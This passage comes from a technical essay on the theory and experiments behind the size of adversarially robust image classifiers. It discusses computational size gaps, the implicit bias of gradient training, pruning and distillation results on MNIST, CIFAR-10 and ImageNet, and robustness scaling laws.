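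Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so hard image tasks would not imply anything they consider false. The optimistic interpretation therefore depends on the intuition that such functions need deliberate design. That intuition is shaky, since the task with noisy codewords of a random code, for instance, takes very little design. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, claim that even a random projection, an ordinary building block of machine learning, carries the hardness of lattice problems. Neither example is about recognising objects, but both make it less safe to assume that hardness appears only by design.

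People are probably the best evidence for optimism, since they learn to recognise cats quickly and are hard to fool with faint changes. But children inherit their visual system from evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to search for a good one. In the task with a pseudorandom function, a learner that started with the key would also find robust classification easy. So human vision suggests that an efficient robust classifier exists for photographs, but it doesn't show that an efficient learner could find one from labelled pictures alone.

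### Whether a size gap implies one-way functions

The theorem of Degwekar and colleagues does not apply to the main task of Garg and colleagues, because an efficient learner succeeds at that task with a large model. A natural task could likewise have a size gap without meeting the theorem's conditions, so what a size gap implies is a separate question.

It implies at least that P differs from NP, provided that a fixed polynomial-time procedure can run the small models. Suppose that an unbounded learner needs only s bits for some task and that P equals NP. An efficient learner can then do the following:

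1. It collects a number of examples proportional to s divided by the target error.
2. It asks whether any s-bit model fits all of them. Checking a proposed model is quick, so this question is in NP, and if P equals NP there is a fast way to answer it.
3. It asks whether such a model exists with 0 as its first bit. If so, it fixes that bit as 0, and otherwise as 1. It continues in the same way through the remaining bits.

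After s + 1 questions, the learner has a complete s-bit model that fits the data. By the union bound over all 2^s models, this model almost certainly predicts new inputs well. With a 100-bit seed, the learner asks 101 questions instead of searching through 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, and the size gap disappears. If even the best model makes some errors, the learner can ask for a model that makes at most a given number of errors.

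The argument also covers robust models. To check one, the learner must confirm that no change within the budget causes an error on any training example. Finding a harmful change is a problem in NP, so if P equals NP, this check is fast and the search for a model proceeds as before.

A size gap can exist even if P equals NP, provided the small models are allowed to be slow to run. Suppose the hidden string is a random entry in a fixed list of 2^λ randomly drawn strings of α bits. A counting argument shows that, for almost every such list, no efficient test can tell its entries from truly random strings. As with a pseudorandom generator, an efficient learner whose model makes fast predictions therefore needs more than α/2 bits. An unbounded learner only has to store the hidden string's position in the list, which takes λ bits, but running its model requires the whole list, which is exponentially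 long.

An unconditional proof that photographs have such a size gap, with small models that run quickly, would therefore also prove that P differs from NP. Nobody is likely to find such a proof soon, so the case for a natural size gap has to rest on experiments or unproved assumptions.

For tasks like those of Garg and colleagues, a size gap also implies one-way functions. Their source picks the seed first, so it generates the small model along with the data. The candidate one-way function turns the source's random bits into a training set. If an efficient algorithm could invert it, a learner could run that algorithm on its training set, recover random bits that would have produced the same data, and read off the small model that goes with them. This model would fit the training set and have only s bits, so the union bound would apply again. For robust models, the inverter has to return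 a nearly random preimage, as in the proof above, so that the recovered model also withstands attacks on the training inputs.

Photographs don't obviously come from a source that first chose a small robust model. For tasks without such a source, one-way functions are sufficient for a size gap, and P ≠ NP is necessary, at least for small models that run quickly. Whether one-way functions are also necessary appears to be open. The difficulty, as with the gap between efficient and unbounded attackers, is that the hard puzzles come without their solutions.

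### Training that favours non-robust networks

The optimistic interpretation would be more convincing if we could explain what is wrong with current algorithms. Several papers since 2022 partly explain this by showing that gradient training can converge to a non-robust network even when a robust one exists.

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They relied on earlier theorems about two standard classification losses. Under these losses, once gradient flow classifies every training example correctly, it approaches (up to scaling) a network that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the sum of the squared weights while giving every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Keeping the weights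 small can make a network less robust, even though small weights tend to make a function smoother.

A version of their example has 100 inputs in 100 dimensions. Input number i has a 10 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. The first 50 inputs belong to class +1 and the rest to class −1. Two networks each use one neuron per coordinate and add up the outputs, with a minus sign for the last 50. If the coordinate has value t, the neuron outputs

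max(0, 0.2t − 1) in the robust network

max(0, 0.1t) in the fragile network

Both networks give every input a score of exactly 1 or −1, as they should. Now an attacker takes an input of class +1 and raises each of the last 50 coordinates by 0.4, a change of length 2.8. In the fragile network, each of those 50 neurons now outputs 0.04. With its weight of −1, this adds up to −2, and the score drops from 1 to −1:

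1 − 50 × 0.1 × 0.4 = −1

In the robust network the same neurons stay at zero, because none of them responds until its coordinate exceeds 5. No change shorter than 5 can flip the robust network's answer. Yet training favours a smaller sum of squared weights, which is 101 for the fragile network and 204 for the robust one. In 10,000 dimensions with 10,000 inputs, the robust network tolerates changes of up to 50, while a change of 2.8 still flips the fragile network's answer.

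Vardi and colleagues proved that the problem extends beyond this example. If the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another and not too numerous, every network that satisfies the first-order conditions is fragile. This is true at any width and from any starting point, and a single perturbation (with its sign reversed for the other class) changes the predicted class of every training input. In experiments, the length of the smallest such perturbation hardly changed across widths from 100 to 8,000.

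The theorem has two main limitations. It measures robustness only on the training inputs, and for random inputs it allows only about √d of them. In experiments with up to d^1.5 inputs, at least 92% of them had the same weakness. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both limitations for data that fall into k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. Up to logarithmic factors, k examples are enough for gradient flow to produce a network that classifies new inputs accurately, however wide the network is. But a perturbation much shorter than √d can change the trained network's answers on new inputs, even though another two-layer network would tolerate changes of order √d. Frei and colleagues contrast this with the law of robustness. A large network may be necessary for robustness, but it isn't sufficient if training doesn't use its size.

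*Feature Averaging* (2024) describes a mechanism for similar data in which each hidden neuron learns an average of many cluster centres instead of specialising in one. Suppose there are 25 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, with perpendicular centres of length 100 and very little noise. A simple averaging model adds up the evidence from all 25 centres, with a plus or minus sign for the class, so that each centre gets a score of 1 or −1. An attacker can push against all 25 at once, so a change of length 20 brings the score to zero. But the centres are 141 apart, so a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example tolerates changes of up to about 70. The paper also finds that more detailed supervision can make networks more robust.

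Nearest-neighbour classification is fast, so this task is not computationally hard, and gradient descent is the wrong algorithm for it. The task also shows why the theorem of Degwekar and colleagues has to quantify over every efficient learner. In the settings of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues, a single perturbation fools every network that gradient flow can converge to. Someone who had tried only gradient methods might wrongly conclude that no efficient learner can resist the attack, and look for a one-way function that the task does not contain.

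Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, found a different weakness in very wide two-layer networks whose weights barely move during training. Theorists study this "lazy" regime because they can prove that training in it is efficient and generalises well. When the weights are still random, the network's score for an input of length 1 is around 1 in size, but its slope is of order √d, so a single gradient step of order 1/√d flips the answer. Lazy training changes the weights too little to fix this. Wang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every network in the regime has a robust risk of at least 90% at a perturbation budget of about that size.

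The same bound applies to adversarial training if the weights stay close enough to their initial values. Gao, Cai and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial training succeeds in a similar regime, but they assumed that a robust network exists there. The result of Wang and colleagues suggests that it may not. In experiments, robust accuracy improved as the weights were allowed to move further.

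At ordinary sizes, though, the theorem guarantees little. It applies only to widths between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, no width meets both limits until d reaches about three million, the number of values in a 1000-by-1000-pixel colour photograph. Wang and colleagues did observe the effect in experiments at much smaller sizes.

The bias of gradient training is a rival to the computational explanation, but it is also incomplete. The results of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues help to explain why networks are fragile after ordinary training, which never shows them an attacked input. But the puzzle about model size comes from adversarial training, which changes what the network is trained to do, and Wang and colleagues cover adversarial training only in the lazy regime. Von Berg and colleagues also found that larger networks were more robust on CIFAR-10, and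 a bias that is the same at every width does not explain this.

For a given task, a single efficient method that outputs a small robust network, for instance by compressing a large one, would refute the claim that limited computation forces robust models to be large. No number of failed training runs can prove the claim, because another algorithm might succeed.

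## What trained networks say about the competing accounts

Researchers have been compressing robust neural networks since at least 2019, mainly to fit them on phones and other small devices. The results also help explain why robust models are large, because the competing accounts lead to different predictions about compression.

The law of robustness compares a model's parameters with its data. Where it applies, no small smooth fit exists, so no learner can find one. With a size gap, a small robust model exists, but no efficient learner can output it. A size gap does not depend on the number of training examples, and in Theorem 20 of Garg and colleagues, the efficient learner's sample bound grows with its model size. Comparing a robust network's parameter count with its number of training examples therefore gives no evidence for or against a size gap.

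If scarce data is the problem, a network should be robust on its training images but fragile on new ones, and more images should help even if the network stays the same size. If the usual training algorithm is the problem, another efficient algorithm should find a small robust network where the usual one fails.

| Account | A large network compressed to a small one | More data for a network of fixed size |
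|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Can stay as robust as it was | Improves robustness |
| Law of robustness | Gets steeper or stops fitting noisy labels | Makes a smooth fit harder |
| Size gap | Loses its robustness below a certain size | Doesn't help if the network is too small |
| Poor algorithms | May be robust where direct training fails | Depends on the algorithm |

### Compression as part of an efficient learner

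Two common ways to compress a trained network are pruning, which removes some of its weights or neurons, and distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate it. Training the large network and compressing it both take polynomial time, so together they form an efficient learner that outputs a small model. If that model is still robust, limited computation does not force robust models for the task to be any larger.

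In the task of Garg and colleagues, for instance, no efficient method could compress the trained model very far, because training the model and then compressing it would amount to an efficient learner that outputs a small model, which Theorems 21 and 22 rule out.

Successful compression doesn't entirely rule out a size gap. If pruning produces a robust network of a million bits, a learner with unlimited computation might find one of only a thousand.

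A size gap for photographs is much harder to confirm than to refute. Nobody can confirm one by exhibiting a small robust network that no efficient learner can find, because whoever exhibits the network must have found it with a feasible amount of computation. The designer of a cryptographic task avoids this problem by choosing the small model first and generating the data from it. Experiments on photographs can only lower the size at which a gap could begin.

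Bubeck and Sellke's proof of the law of robustness also covers distilled and pruned networks. Only the nonzero weights count, so removing 99% of them raises the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about √100, or 10, ignoring logarithms. But the bound doesn't apply to a pruned network that has stopped fitting mislabelled images, so such a network can be both small and smooth.

### Small networks that fail to train

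The best-known evidence that robustness requires size comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained a series of networks on MNIST, each with layers twice as wide as the one before. The smallest had two filters (small pattern detectors that the network slides across the picture) in its first layer and four in its second, followed by a layer of 64 neurons, for a total of about 13,000 parameters. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters, so the network four times as wide has about 200,000 and the one 16 times as wide has about 3 million.

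Each network was trained on unperturbed pictures, on pictures changed by a one-step attack, and on pictures changed by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the network's loss, while keeping it within 0.3 of its original value on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

The smallest networks could learn to classify unperturbed digits accurately, but when trained against PGD, they assigned every image to the same class. Bubeck and Sellke read the plotted results as showing that robust accuracy jumps from about 10% to about 90% at width 4, then rises more slowly to about 95% at width 16.

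Scarce data can't explain why the small networks failed, because they failed even on their training pictures, unlike the network of Schmidt and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues concluded that robust classification needs a more complicated boundary between the classes, which a small network can't represent. But the small networks would also fail if robust networks of that size existed and training didn't find them, either because no efficient learner can or because this particular algorithm is poor. Wider networks also use more computation in every training step, so width wasn't the only thing that varied.

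### Comparing the jump with the law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke compared these results with their law. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million if every pixel counts as a dimension. They instead assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. The networks became robust between 200,000 and 3 million parameters, which is closer to that estimate than to the tens of thousands given by the classical rule of one parameter per example. Bubeck and Sellke called the comparison "highly speculative" because of the problems with dimension, noise and robust risk described earlier.

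One dataset also provides only one value of n and one of d, so the jump at 200,000 parameters would fit a rule of three or four parameters per example about as well as it fits nd. Separating the two rules would require varying n and d to see whether the jump moves.

Bubeck and Sellke applied the same reasoning to ImageNet, which they describe as 14 million pictures with about 200,000 values each. They guessed that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000 and concluded that a good robust model needs at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks trained robustly on ImageNet at the time had between 100 million and a billion parameters, which is too few if the guess is right.

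However, they also cite an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is only about 40. With that figure, nd is 560 million, and some existing networks were already large enough. They doubt that such estimates suit their purpose, because data on a surface of small radius behave as if they had more dimensions. But the prediction changes too much with the assumed dimension to show that robust ImageNet models fall short because they are too small.

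### Pruning succeeds where direct training fails

In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) used the same MNIST networks and attack budget. They confirmed that direct adversarial training fails at widths 1 and 2, then started with wider networks and combined adversarial training with pruning.

Their method keeps a second, pruned copy of the weights and alternates between two steps:

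1. It trains the network on attacked pictures, with a penalty that pulls its weights towards the pruned copy.
2. It updates the copy by keeping the filters with the largest weights and setting the rest to zero.

The network and its copy gradually converge, and the filters at zero can then be removed. The table gives the percentage of attacked test pictures each network classified correctly.

| Final width | Trained directly | Pruned from width 4 | Pruned from width 8 | Pruned from width 16 |
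|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.35 | 89.41 | 92.16 | 87.79 |
| 2 | 11.35 | 91.77 | 93.93 | 89.95 |
| 4 | 91.38 | – | 94.27 | 94.77 |
| 8 | 93.51 | – | – | 95.44 |

A network of width 1, with about 13,000 parameters, can be slightly more robust than a directly trained network with 200,000. So a small robust network exists, and an efficient learner can find it. If MNIST has a size gap at this level of robustness, the gap must begin below 13,000 parameters.

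The result also changes the meaning of the jump at about 200,000 parameters, which Bubeck and Sellke compared with nd. Direct training starts to work at that size, but much smaller robust networks exist. This does not refute their theorem, because the pruned network makes some errors even on unperturbed digits and may not fit any label noise. But the jump is no longer evidence that a robust MNIST classifier needs about nd parameters.

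Direct training seems to fail because it gets stuck. A network gets an accuracy of 11.35% by labelling every test digit "1". Ye and colleagues link this result to a saddle point, where the loss is nearly flat in every direction although better solutions exist elsewhere. They tried to avoid it at width 1 with seven ways of setting the initial weights and several optimisers, using ten random seeds. Only two combinations succeeded, one of them in a single trial out of ten, and the resulting networks were much less accurate than the best pruned one. Copying the initial weights from a wider network didn't help at width 1 either.

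On this evidence, MNIST belongs in the fifth of the five worlds, where an efficient method can find a small robust network but the standard method does not. The extra parameters help during training and can be removed afterwards.

The exact accuracies depend on the attack. Mądry and colleagues found that their network of width 16 got 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, but 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starting points. Ye and colleagues used 40 steps, so a stronger attack would probably lower their figures by a few points, but it could hardly explain the difference between 11% and 92%.

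MNIST is an unusually easy case, though, because its pixels are nearly all black or white, and rounding them to one or the other undoes most perturbations. A small robust classifier is less surprising for MNIST than it would be for photographs.

### Pruning networks for photographs

On CIFAR-10, pruning recovers less of the difference between small and large networks. Ye and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, at full width and at fractions down to one sixteenth. With direct adversarial training, the narrowest network classified 34.4% of attacked pictures correctly and the full-width one 49.3%. Pruning a wider network to the narrowest size gave about 38%, which closed about a quarter of the gap, and the starting width made almost no difference. *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021) similarly reports that robustness on CIFAR-10 falls as compression increases, but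 that a pruned large network is more robust than an unpruned one with a similar number of parameters.

The other three quarters of the gap may exist because no narrow network can reach 49% robust accuracy, because no efficient learner can find one that does, or because pruning methods are not yet good enough. Later work supports the last explanation for at least part of the gap.

Earlier pruning methods usually removed the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead gave every weight an importance score and adjusted the scores by gradient descent on the robust training objective, using attacked pictures. They then kept the weights with the highest scores and trained those a little further. The table shows their results for VGG-16, another standard network, on CIFAR-10. Each figure is again the percentage of attacked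 pictures classified correctly, which was 51.9% for the unpruned network.

| Weights removed | Small network trained directly | Smallest weights removed | Importance scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45.6 | 47.7 | 49.5 |
| 95% | 42.3 | 45.2 | 48.7 |
| 99% | 24.6 | 34.1 | 41.7 |

With 99% of the weights removed, the three methods produce networks with the same number of weights, but their robust accuracies differ by up to 17 points. Someone who had tried only direct training might have mistaken its 24.6% for the limit at that size. The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports the same pattern in other work, where compression can preserve robustness if the method takes it into account, but naive compression may reduce it.

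Sehwag and colleagues also removed 99% of the weights of a Wide ResNet with about 6 million parameters. The remaining 60,000 or so gave 47.3% robust accuracy. Three years earlier, Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8% under PGD with the same perturbation budget, using a network with layers ten times the usual width. The 2020 method also trained on extra unlabelled images, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, the network size that seemed necessary for a given level of robustness had fallen sharply.

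The number of surviving weights understates model size as Garg and colleagues measure it, because storing the network also requires recording where those weights sit. Suppose a network has 10 million weights and pruning leaves 100,000. Sehwag and colleagues found that 8 bits per weight were enough for their pruned networks, with accuracy falling by less than half a percentage point, so the values take 800,000 bits. Recording which weights survived takes about 800,000 more. The total, 1.6 million bits, is still only 1/200 of the original network's size at 32 bits per weight.

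Choosing which weights to keep can itself make a network robust. Sehwag and colleagues took a VGG-16 network that was trained only on unperturbed images and misclassified every attacked image. Removing half of its weights, without changing the others, raised its robust accuracy to 43.5%. A network that gradient training has left fragile can contain a much more robust one, and an efficient search can find it.

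All these accuracies come from tests against efficient attackers, so they might overstate robustness against a computationally unbounded one. Sehwag and colleagues therefore also measured certified accuracy, the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly with a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. For one CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy was 45.5% before pruning and 46.2% after they had removed 95% of the weights. The perturbation budget was only a quarter of the one used for the attacks, but within it the pruned network's certified accuracy holds however much computation the attacker has.

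On ImageNet, the hardest case, the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 32.0% to 21.4% when Sehwag and colleagues removed 95% of its weights, and to 13.0% when they removed 99%. Removing 99% also reduced its accuracy on unperturbed images from 60.2% to 31.5%, so the remaining weights may have been too few for the task even without an attacker. Measuring how much of the loss is specific to robustness would require pruning an ordinarily trained network to the same size for comparison.

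### More data, more computation and larger networks

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 46% in 2017 to about 71% in 2023, while networks, training sets and training compute all grew. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tried to separate these influences in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million pictures made by image generators. Nearly all runs used each picture only once. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the full range, the same limit as in the CIFAR-10 attacks above.

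They fitted several formulas to the results. For a network with p parameters and n training pictures, one of them gives the loss (a measure that combines errors with and without an attack) as

loss = A/p^u + B/n^v + E

where A, B, E, u and v are constants estimated from the experiments. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited amount of both, and it is higher when the synthetic pictures are less realistic.

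With realistic pictures, extra computation is best used to increase model size and data at nearly the same rate. According to the fit, the best use of a hundred times as much computation is to train a model with about 9 times as many parameters on 11 times as many pictures. With the least realistic pictures, a simpler fit gave about 29 times as many parameters and only 3.5 times as many pictures. An experiment on poor data can therefore make robustness seem to depend more on model size than it would if the data were good.

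Earlier work had used networks that were too large for the amount of computation used to train them. The previous record of 70.69% was set by a network with 267 million parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with a network of 79 million parameters and the same amount of training computation. Training computation is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of pictures, so the smaller network could train on more than three times as many pictures. They also estimated that halving a network's size from the best value requires only about 10% more computation, provided that the training set grows to compensate.

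Extra data can make up for a smaller network only up to a point. As the network shrinks, the first term of the formula grows until it alone exceeds the larger network's loss, which no amount of extra data can then match. The fitted formula therefore implies a minimum size for each level of robustness. But it describes one training method applied to one family of networks, and the pruning experiments show how much such a minimum can depend on the method.

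The law of robustness does not explain why size helped in these runs. It applies to models that fit noisy labels, and a network trained on each picture only once has little chance to fit them. Some of the networks also had far fewer parameters than training pictures. For a network of fixed size, the law implies that more examples make a smooth fit harder, but here more examples reduced the loss.

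Size and data also grow together for the efficient learner in Theorem 20. But that is weak evidence for a size gap, because language models follow nearly the same rule when nobody attacks them, as Bartoldson and colleagues point out. The loss also falls gradually as networks grow, whereas in the task of Garg and colleagues a model of half the required size does hardly better than guessing. A photograph could combine many hidden tasks with different size thresholds, which would make the loss fall smoothly, but nobody has identified such a task.

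Synthetic pictures may help because computation is limited, rather than because the original data lacks information. If an image generator learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, its output contains no information about the task beyond those pictures and its designers' assumptions. A learner with unlimited computation and the same assumptions could have done just as well with the original pictures. In that case, the extra pictures compensate for a weakness in how efficient learners use data. This explanation involves no cryptography and doesn't imply that the final model has to be large.

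The best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained reached 73.71% accuracy under attack in 2024. They predicted that this accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited model size and data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

Some of the remaining errors occur because the attack changes what the picture shows. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures that the best network got wrong. From their answers, the team judged that 727 no longer showed their original class. Some showed nothing recognisable, and others looked enough like a different class to fool most of the people as well as the network. The study was small, and its participants were not independent. But if its estimate is about right, attacks within the standard budget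 change the true label of roughly 7% of the test pictures, and no network of any size should be expected to give the original answer for those.
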